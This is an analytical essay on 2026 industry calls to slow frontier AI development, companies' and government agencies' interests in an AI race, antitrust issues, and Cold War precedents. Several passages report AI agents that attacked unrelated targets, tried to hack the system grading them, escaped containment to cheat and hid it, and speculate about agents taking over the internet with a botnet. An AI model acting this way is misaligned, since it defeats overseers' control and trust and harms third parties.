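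Restricting a release does little to slow AI progress, since the company can still use the model to build the next one. If every developer withheld its best models, capabilities could advance as fast as before, and the public would know less about them. In September 2026, the industry's leaders discussed slowing development itself.

### Amodei's essay of September 12

Some of the people who build frontier models warned in an open letter that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They urged the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that they did not say how pacing would work.

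In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

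He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify them.

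Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets evaluators check whether a company is slowing down but doesn't itself slow the company. In the essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to go slower without committing Anthropic to do so alone. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." The proposal is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic would put safety above its own interests, since he expected the company to give up little.

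He argued that American developers can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead is six months and American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. In that year the Americans make the progress that would have taken six months at their old speed, so they gain six months for safety work, the same amount as the lead they gave up.

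Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In May, Anthropic had estimated the American lead at several months or more, which may not be enough. If it is not, either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too, which helps explain why Amodei combined pacing with tighter controls on chips. Chinese developers might slow down even without an agreement if they had fewer new American models to copy, which would allow more time.

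Bauschard finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei fears that AI in general could escape human control, yet he assumes that AI built by the Chinese state would stay under the state's control. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. But if those risks are as large as he thinks, a reckless Chinese project is less likely to give China the military dominance he fears.

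### Nine hours of agreement, and a dissent

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the responses to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. In his post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman wrote that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work.

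Altman also said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Musk's support is harder to rely on, because he signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, disagreed. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes him as wanting AI developed "as fast as we can." He put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. But only weeks earlier, he had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Later that month, he questioned Amodei at the White House about his warnings (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang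 questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*).

Nvidia sells chips that customers might feel less urgency to buy in a slowdown, and Huang took a harder line just after those customers had started talking about one. This fits an explanation based on Nvidia's interests. He may also simply have thought the predictions of extinction were wrong and said so when they became news. He could consistently believe that a laboratory in trouble should slow down and that the world is safe until 2030.

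### Did new evidence change their minds?

Amodei says he is calling for a slowdown because the facts changed. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he calls the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down." In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives weight to new events. He describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing, and he cites a report by Anthropic that users had tried to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons.

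The timing supports this explanation. Earlier in the year, Amodei had argued that slowing down would only let authoritarian countries go ahead, and in May Anthropic described America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage." The acceleration and the Hugging Face attack came after that. In September he still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, so he had not abandoned his earlier view.

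But the acceleration could equally have been a reason to go faster, since it makes a small lead more likely to grow into a large one. The Hugging Face attack is a better reason to slow down, because a developer lost control of its agents, which would be dangerous for whoever was ahead.

New evidence also doesn't explain why four companies agreed within nine hours, because their leaders had known about the attack for weeks. Even if all of them had honestly changed their minds, something else must have made that Saturday a good time to say so publicly.

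### Did slowing down suit them?

Chinese commentators pointed to Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, said that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Revenue growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggested that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

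The share sale is a weak explanation for Amodei's first essay. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the essay, and he thinks the markets gave companies a strong reason not to slow down. OpenAI postponed its share sale. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November, and less than two weeks later Amodei published a second essay with more specific commitments. If he had wanted only to prepare investors for the sale, he would have had less reason to publish another essay afterwards, though he and his colleagues presumably still care about the share price.

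Anthropic also does not seem to have wanted to slow down to save money, because a company that hoped to spend less on computing power would not have promised to buy so much of it. Global Times lists the computing deals Anthropic had recently made, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon. The newspaper fairly cites them as evidence of hypocrisy.

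Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that only they can afford. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that testing and audits would burden newcomers more than established developers. Dave Karpf (2026), who studies the writings of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei believes what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others.

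Amodei's second essay is some evidence against the view that Anthropic is using regulation to protect itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that companies that obey a new AI law should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally want one national standard and immunity for those who meet it. His support for tighter chip controls on China is more convenient for Anthropic, because they would hold back some of its competitors.

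The most plausible self-interested explanation is political. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging the House Speaker to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. On this view, the companies were protecting their autonomy, as they had when they used China to argue against regulation. This would explain the timing better than new evidence does, although someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would also speak up when legislators were listening.

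### Could none of them slow down alone?

The remaining explanation is that developers wanted to go slower for some time but feared their competitors would not. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. Martin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

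An assurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. A company with the payoffs given earlier for countries (3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone) would race even if it were certain that its competitor would hold back, so only a law or some other penalty could stop it.

Suppose a company fears AI enough to value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. It would prefer to slow down if its competitor did. If *p* is the chance that the competitor slows down, slowing down is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better only if *p* is above 0.8. Two companies could both sincerely want to slow down and still race because each was only 70 percent sure that the other would slow down. A public commitment that outsiders can check might then be enough to get both to slow down.

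This fits how quickly the others followed Amodei. It also fits Anthropic's record better than OpenAI's, because a company that wanted to slow down but was afraid to do so alone should have welcomed a law that bound everyone. Anthropic had lobbied for stronger regulation, which would have slowed its competitors too. OpenAI had cited the race with China in asking for lighter rules, and its president had helped launch a super PAC to support candidates friendly to the industry.

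David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, thought the companies needed no help to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he replied that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it." He told them to stop asking for an approval process, or for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." He thought product liability and the market already disciplined them. He wrote that if they did not slow down voluntarily, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture."

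Sacks was right that any of the companies could slow down to some extent without permission. But his test assumes that a company which sincerely wants a slowdown would accept falling behind to get it. The company in the example above would not accept that if it thought its competitors would probably keep racing. His advice to agree not to build superintelligence is also hard to reconcile with his refusal of antitrust relief, because such an agreement could get the companies into legal trouble.

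### The antitrust dispute

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow down, including after it sees a competitor do so. If several companies agree to limit what they build, they may be breaking the law even if their reasons are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

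Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could hold safety talks. On September 18, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed AI company). According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit shows that the legal risk Amodei raised was real, although filing a suit doesn't prove its claims, and publicly supporting the same policy is very different from signing a contract.

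Altman said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver, so antitrust law doesn't justify doing nothing. The law matters more for limits on the pace of development, where each company wants to know what the others will do. In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which safety talks are lawful without allowing companies to discuss prices or divide up customers.

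### What the companies did next

The companies kept releasing models in the autumn. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra shortly before the essay and followed it with GPT-6.2 in November. Google released four models in seven weeks, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Counting releases exaggerates the pace somewhat, since Neon's main advantage over the best models was its lower cost, and work on all of these models had probably started before September. But Google still advanced the frontier less than seven weeks after Hassabis had endorsed pacing, with Gemini 4 Carbon scoring nine points above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index.

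Anthropic had not slowed its own work by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Global Times. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that by November 30, when Amodei published his second essay, the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

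Anthropic was taking in about $68 billion a year. If the new model would have raised that by 20 percent, a figure invented for illustration, six weeks without it would cost roughly $1.6 billion in sales, nearly three times the $567 million operating loss that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. The company would lose less if its customers waited, and more if they moved to a competitor.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step toward a speed limit. If each new model made research 30 percent faster than the last, and a new one arrived every 91 days, the company would lose only about 3 days of research per model by waiting, or less than 4 percent of the total.

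*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the two measures alongside a proposal for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Amodei also concedes that leading the industry speeds it up, but he thinks Anthropic can improve other companies' behavior more from that position, partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits in a footnote that this also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others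 to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and he thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate. If Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place, staying in the lead is the choice that benefits the company, and Amodei does not show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that recent gains in capability had come more from better algorithms than from greater computing power, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, a government that limited only the size of training runs could miss much of the progress it wanted to slow, and would have to measure what models can do.

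This conclusion suits Anthropic in one respect, because outsiders can count chips more easily than judge capabilities. But Kaplan's disclosure was inconvenient for the company, because it gave legislators a reason to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's 2025 law on frontier models and regulate more of Anthropic's models. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so there is still a case for limiting it.

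By early December, Anthropic had accepted some disadvantage, apparently without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This supports the view that its leaders had changed their minds, and it weakens the claim that the company could do nothing alone. Its interests seem to have affected the terms it proposed, especially on China and on staying in the lead, more than its decision to ask for a slower pace. The evidence of a similar change is weaker for OpenAI, which had put off its share sale but kept releasing models, and weaker still for Google.

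### What would refute an explanation from interest

Someone determined to explain every decision by self-interest can explain these cases too. They can say that a developer speeds up to win customers and slows down to look responsible or to keep out newcomers. Musk, for example, may have supported a slowdown because his AI company has trailed the leaders and could use the time to catch up. But if he had opposed one, they could have said that a company in his position needs to move fast, or that he wants Anthropic to keep growing because SpaceX sells it computing power. Self-interest could have explained either position, so his support for a slowdown is not evidence that self-interest motivated it.

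The explanation is worth testing only if it specifies the interest and predicts what the developer will do when that interest conflicts with its stated reasons. If the companies supported pacing in September mainly to avoid a crackdown, they should stop supporting it once legislators lose interest, and they should oppose any bill that limits their own speed. If they keep asking for binding limits after the political pressure has passed, avoiding a crackdown was probably not their main reason.

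A stronger test would be a long delay that visibly hurts the company. Suppose a developer holds back a valuable model for several months, although outside evaluators confirm that it is ready for sale and no law or threatened law requires the delay. Competitors refuse to follow, and customers leave. Commercial interest could not explain that decision. Someone could still argue that the developer hoped to protect its reputation, but they would have to say how large a loss it would accept to do so. Otherwise, the commercial explanation could again account for any decision.

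Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to show whether the company's interests explain its belief that AI must be built fast, and it was still near the top of the rankings in November. Amodei says he would postpone pretraining further if necessary. A better test would be if Google or OpenAI took a clear lead while Anthropic's safety work was still unfinished. If Anthropic kept waiting, the simple explanation that its belief follows from its interests would fail. If it started training and cited its competitor's lead, either interest or a sincere fear of a less careful rival could explain the decision.

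## What national security agencies gain and lose from an AI race

National security agencies, like companies, can gain from the belief in an AI race. In the 1980s an American defense agency won about $1 billion for research on intelligent machines, partly by warning Congress about Japan, although its director did not think the Japanese were much of a threat. This is the closest precedent for today's argument about China, and historians have interviewed many of the people involved.

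### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. According to *Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the work from 1982, the computers would use many processors at once to draw logical inferences from stored knowledge.

The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum specialized in expert systems, programs that imitate an expert by applying rules taken from the expert's practice. The Japanese planners consulted him, and in a 1981 speech in Tokyo he praised their project and called for more international collaboration. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that he then went home and toured computer science departments to warn that the project threatened the United States. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued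 that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and that Americans needed a large project of their own.

Government funding for AI had fallen sharply in the 1970s, and Garvey thinks Feigenbaum used the Japanese threat to bring it back. But Feigenbaum paid for the tour himself, which suggests he was also worried.

### How DARPA used the threat

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research that might help the armed forces. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace its response to Japan's project to Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office. Kahn thought that university computer research had been short of money since the mid-1970s, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He took the idea of a large new program to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the fall of 1981, when the Japanese happened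 to be announcing their project.

Kahn already wanted the program for his own reasons, and he used Japan to justify the cost. In his proposal of September 1982, he asked for roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field." By May 1983, a new draft named the Soviet Union as the rival instead of Japan.

Cooper presented the program differently to each audience. He told researchers mainly about the money for their field. He promised the armed services a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. He talked to Congress about Japan.

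The military case was reasonable. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), describes a radar that was supposed to follow enemy aircraft through any maneuver. The enemy sent planes in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers needed several days to fix it. A computer that could adapt by itself would have been valuable whatever the Japanese were doing, and the plan's executive summary does not mention Japan.

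Cooper and Kahn had both come back from Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper later told the historians, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan to collect material for it.

Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending much more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

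By his own account, Cooper used the threat as a pretext. He found people who were already frightened and did not tell them what he had concluded in Japan. Others who stood to gain seem to have been sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a DARPA-funded laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that the Japanese would get American ideas to market first, and he was writing to the heads of computer companies about it on his own initiative.

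In 1982 DARPA requested $757 million, about 0.3 percent of the defense budget. The new program was a negligible expense for the Defense Department, but it was larger than everything Kahn's office had spent in its first two decades. The office therefore had a much stronger reason than the department to emphasize a foreign threat, and it also employed the people best able to judge whether the threat was real.

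### What the two projects achieved

DARPA spent $1.0 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993 but did not produce the thinking machines it had promised. It canceled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments. But programs for recognizing speech and understanding ordinary language met or exceeded their goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that one logistics program helped so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything the project had spent on AI.

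The program did well at rebuilding American computer research, which was what Kahn had wanted most. One participant at a 1985 conference called it a success already because "We've got the money." When it became clear that the program would not produce intelligent machines, DARPA shifted to very fast conventional computing, and Congress never asked for a proper accounting of the original goals.

DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history. A later head of its computing office decided to cancel the contract because he thought a favorable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. He relented, then withdrew support again, and the historians finished without DARPA's money. They never got full access to its files, though they saw little sign that anyone was hiding anything. Outsiders can be unable to check an agency's record simply because no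 one inside sees a reason to help them.

The Japanese project fell short too. It received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). When it ended in 1992, the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. A New York Times article from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, explained that the computer industry had moved in another direction, but credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the project's technical work, particularly the large gains it had demonstrated from using many processors at once.

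Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) say in *Japan's technology policy* that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the whole world. Garvey also finds that the project's plans did not include any commercial products, which makes it less likely that this account is just an excuse for its failure to produce successful ones.

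The Americans therefore spent more than twice as much as the Japanese in response to a threat that was mostly imaginary. Garvey adds that the size of the American program helped inspire a European one worth $1.5 billion over five years. Each government could point to the others as a reason to spend more.

Still, the worst likely result of that mistake was wasted money, and much of the research proved useful. Exaggerating a threat would do far more harm today if it led a government to accept a greater risk of losing control of AI. Today's rival is also much closer than DARPA's leaders thought Japan was.

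Cooper's career also includes evidence that agencies do not always seek bigger budgets. He and his superior, Richard DeLauer, doubted that Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles could work. They helped move the project out of DARPA, and the agency lost $400 million and a research program on advanced chips as a result. Cooper said he liked to see results before he died and did not expect any from missile defense.

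### One government, several organizations

Organizations within the US government have different stakes in an AI race. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, can use the race to justify requests for money and for relief from the rules that slow its purchases. But its own troops would suffer if it rushed unreliable systems into combat. Money for AI may also come at the expense of ships and aircraft, whose supporters have as much reason to resist as Curtis LeMay had to resist missiles that competed with his bombers.

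Intelligence agencies become more important when politicians want to know what China is doing, but fast public releases of AI models could hurt them. These agencies break into foreign computers partly through software flaws that nobody else has noticed. A model such as Claude Mythos Preview helps companies find and repair such flaws, and each repair may close a way in. An agency might reasonably prefer that powerful models exist but few people have them.

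The Energy Department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest scientific computers. They especially like comparisons with the Manhattan Project because it created the oldest of them. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build a shared AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The laboratories gain equipment and a national purpose from the mission. But they also test commercial models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, so stricter safety rules would give them work too. In any race, they could lose staff to AI companies, which pay much better.

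The White House gets a popular national cause and some of the credit for an investment boom, but it would also get much of the blame for a disaster. Its officials often bring views from their previous jobs. Transformer notes that Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main technology advisers, was a managing director at Scale AI, and that Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." For officials who agree with him, the race is about whose chips and software the world uses, so a slowdown in frontier research would matter less to them than losing a foreign market.

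### Two commissions and a Manhattan Project

Congress has also set up commissions to advise it. A temporary commission has no permanent staff or budget to protect, so its members' other interests probably matter more than its own.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its other members included former defense officials and executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans." It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with commercial suppliers.

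Congress had good reason to appoint people from the industry, because most of those who understood the technology worked there. The Air Force had likewise needed John von Neumann's committee of outside experts to tell it how soon it could have missiles. But a commission that includes suppliers is poorly placed to judge whether the government should buy more from them. The members also made recommendations that did not serve their own interests, such as tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

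The Pentagon only partly followed the advice on spending. According to Transformer, the department's request for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, whereas a fivefold increase would have brought it to $4 billion. The 2024 request was also only about 0.2 percent of the $842 billion that the department requested in total for that year. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

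The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a permanent body whose job is to look for dangers in America's relations with China, and it would have less to do if it found none. In November 2024 it recommended, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for the supplies they needed. Private companies would build AGI with public money under this plan, whereas in the original Manhattan Project the government owned the atomic bomb and decided who could work on it.

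The case for such a program depended on China trying to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found nothing in the commission's report to support that claim. The members may have seen intelligence that they could not publish, but readers had no way to judge it.

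### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy from the Department of War (2026) under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance." *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the strategy's main parts, including seven "Pace-Setting Projects," orders to open up the department's data, and more computing power.

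Hegseth wrote that "This transformation is a race." But in the passage quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, he attributed the speed of the race to American commercial innovation and told the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries," which does not describe a country about to fall behind. Emil Michael, who runs the department's research, promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry," ExecutiveGov reports.

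The department is partly trying to keep up with its own suppliers by using models they have already built, which is a different race from the one to build superintelligence. A military could adopt AI quickly while developers improved their models slowly, and might find this easier because it would not have to retrain people for a new model every few months. But Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Officials who accept this view when using AI are unlikely to be strict with the people who build it.

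The language has spread through the department. The U.S. Navy has adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" fleet, which it says took more than a year to prepare. In a passage of his memorandum quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, Hegseth promised to put the department's full weight behind the effort, along with an "expanding corps of private sector partners." Any office seeking money now has an obvious phrase to use in its request, whatever its staff believe about China.

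The race also gives agencies a reason to avoid outside limits. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, says that more than 120 countries support a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The United States is among the few powerful countries that oppose even discussing one. Military officers understandably fear giving up a weapon that an enemy might keep. A treaty would also let foreigners decide which weapons American officers could use, and armies have long disliked such interference.

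### An agency that buys slowly

The Pentagon hasn't acted much like an organization that has long believed it was in a race. Michael himself says it has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. His job is to speed things up, which gives him a reason to criticize his predecessors, but the problem is old. A Westinghouse executive whom Roland and Shiman quote recalled that when the Pentagon began a program to improve its chips in 1979, no American weapon had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games.

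Roland and Shiman also write that Cooper, then at NASA, approved an experimental supercomputer within a week of hearing the idea. Officials took a year to issue a request for proposals, and another ten months passed before the study phase began. The computer arrived six years after Cooper approved it.

Delays like this do not prove that officials lack urgency. An official can sincerely believe that China is about to pull ahead and still have to wait for a contract, because Congress approves money a year at a time and agencies must follow competitive bidding rules meant to prevent favoritism and waste. But someone who has spent years fighting those rules also has a reason to welcome a race, because competition with China is a stronger argument for removing them than tedium is.

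### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose models it was already using on classified networks. Officials wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

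If speed had been the department's only concern, it could have accepted the two restrictions and kept one of the best models available. Hegseth instead gave up a capable supplier to establish that companies could not limit what the military did with their products. The loss was smaller than it might have been because the department had alternatives. Annett and Giordano mention its plans to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on both its classified and unclassified networks.

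A respectable argument for Hegseth's position is that in a democracy, elected officials and the laws they pass should decide how the armed forces fight, and a company that can withdraw its software in the middle of a war has a power that voters never gave it. Anthropic's position also has a respectable argument behind it, since existing law was not written with this technology in mind. The two sides disagreed over who sets the limits, but both wanted the military to use AI.

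Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, describes a second episode. He writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's as well. He says the government acted after a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that outside experts said the same weakness affected every frontier model. Parekh is a commentator who was not involved in the decision, so his description of the motives deserves some caution.

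If he has the main facts right, the government stopped the leading American developer from selling its best models for nearly three weeks during what officials called a race. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington puts speed above everything else. The government may have acted out of real concern about safety, but if every frontier model had the same weakness, that concern alone does not easily explain why it began with Anthropic, a company it was already in conflict with.

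### Official replies to the calls for a slowdown

When the heads of the leading developers asked for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues also quote him as saying that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would keep leading. Together, those claims do not justify opposing every slowdown. The country could give up part of a secure lead to improve safety, and Trump should not be so confident of keeping the lead if a delay of a few months would lose it.

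They also cite a September 14 New York Times headline that attributed to Trump the view that "a smart president is all that's needed" to rein in AI. On that view, AI sometimes needs restraint, and the president should decide when. Earlier in the year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had similarly written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard.

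People who had left office were more open to limits. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that Barack Obama wanted the public to have a say in how AI develops, and that Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements. This roughly fits the idea that holding office makes people keener on racing, but Obama and Harris are Democrats and Trump is a Republican, so party could explain the difference just as well. A better comparison would follow the same officials before, during and after their time in government.

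### Speed or control

The government's interest in control explains more of this record than its interest in speed. The Pentagon wants to adopt AI quickly, but it broke with a leading supplier over who would decide how to use it. A few months after the government reportedly imposed a short slowdown, the White House rejected one that companies had proposed. At the end of September, it got the companies to sign the White House Accord on terms it had announced itself.

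Attacking quickly also helped armies before 1914 keep control, but for an American agency today, speed and control can conflict. The fastest way to get more capable AI is to let companies build it and accept their terms, but the agency then depends on a few suppliers who know more about the technology than it does. An agency that wanted control above all might prefer slower progress with its own people in charge.

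This suggests a way to tell which one officials want. Suppose Congress gave a federal agency the power to limit how fast developers improve their models, with inspectors to enforce the limit. Officials who oppose pacing because they fear China should oppose this law too, since it would slow American companies just as much as a voluntary agreement. If the same officials dropped their objections once they held the power, fear of falling behind was probably not the main reason they objected in September.

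## Correction by independent knowledge of the rival

A government can sometimes correct an exaggerated belief about a rival by finding out what the rival is doing. This is hard because the people who hold the belief often also collect the evidence. In the 1950s the US Air Force estimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had while it was asking Congress for bombers and missiles of its own. Other agencies took about six years to show that its estimates were far too high.

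### The bomber gap

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show saw ten of the new Soviet long-range bombers, called Bisons, fly past, followed by nine more and then another nine. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had about twice as many Bisons as they had shown. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft had apparently circled the reviewing stand in different formations.

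In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird reprint the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how the analysts forecast Soviet bomber production. The analysts took the floor space of the Moscow bomber factory from captured German photographs. They assumed that the factory worked two shifts, that its workers would get faster at the rate American aircraft workers did, and that a second factory would open. From this they forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. They also believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, so the forecast matched their expectations.

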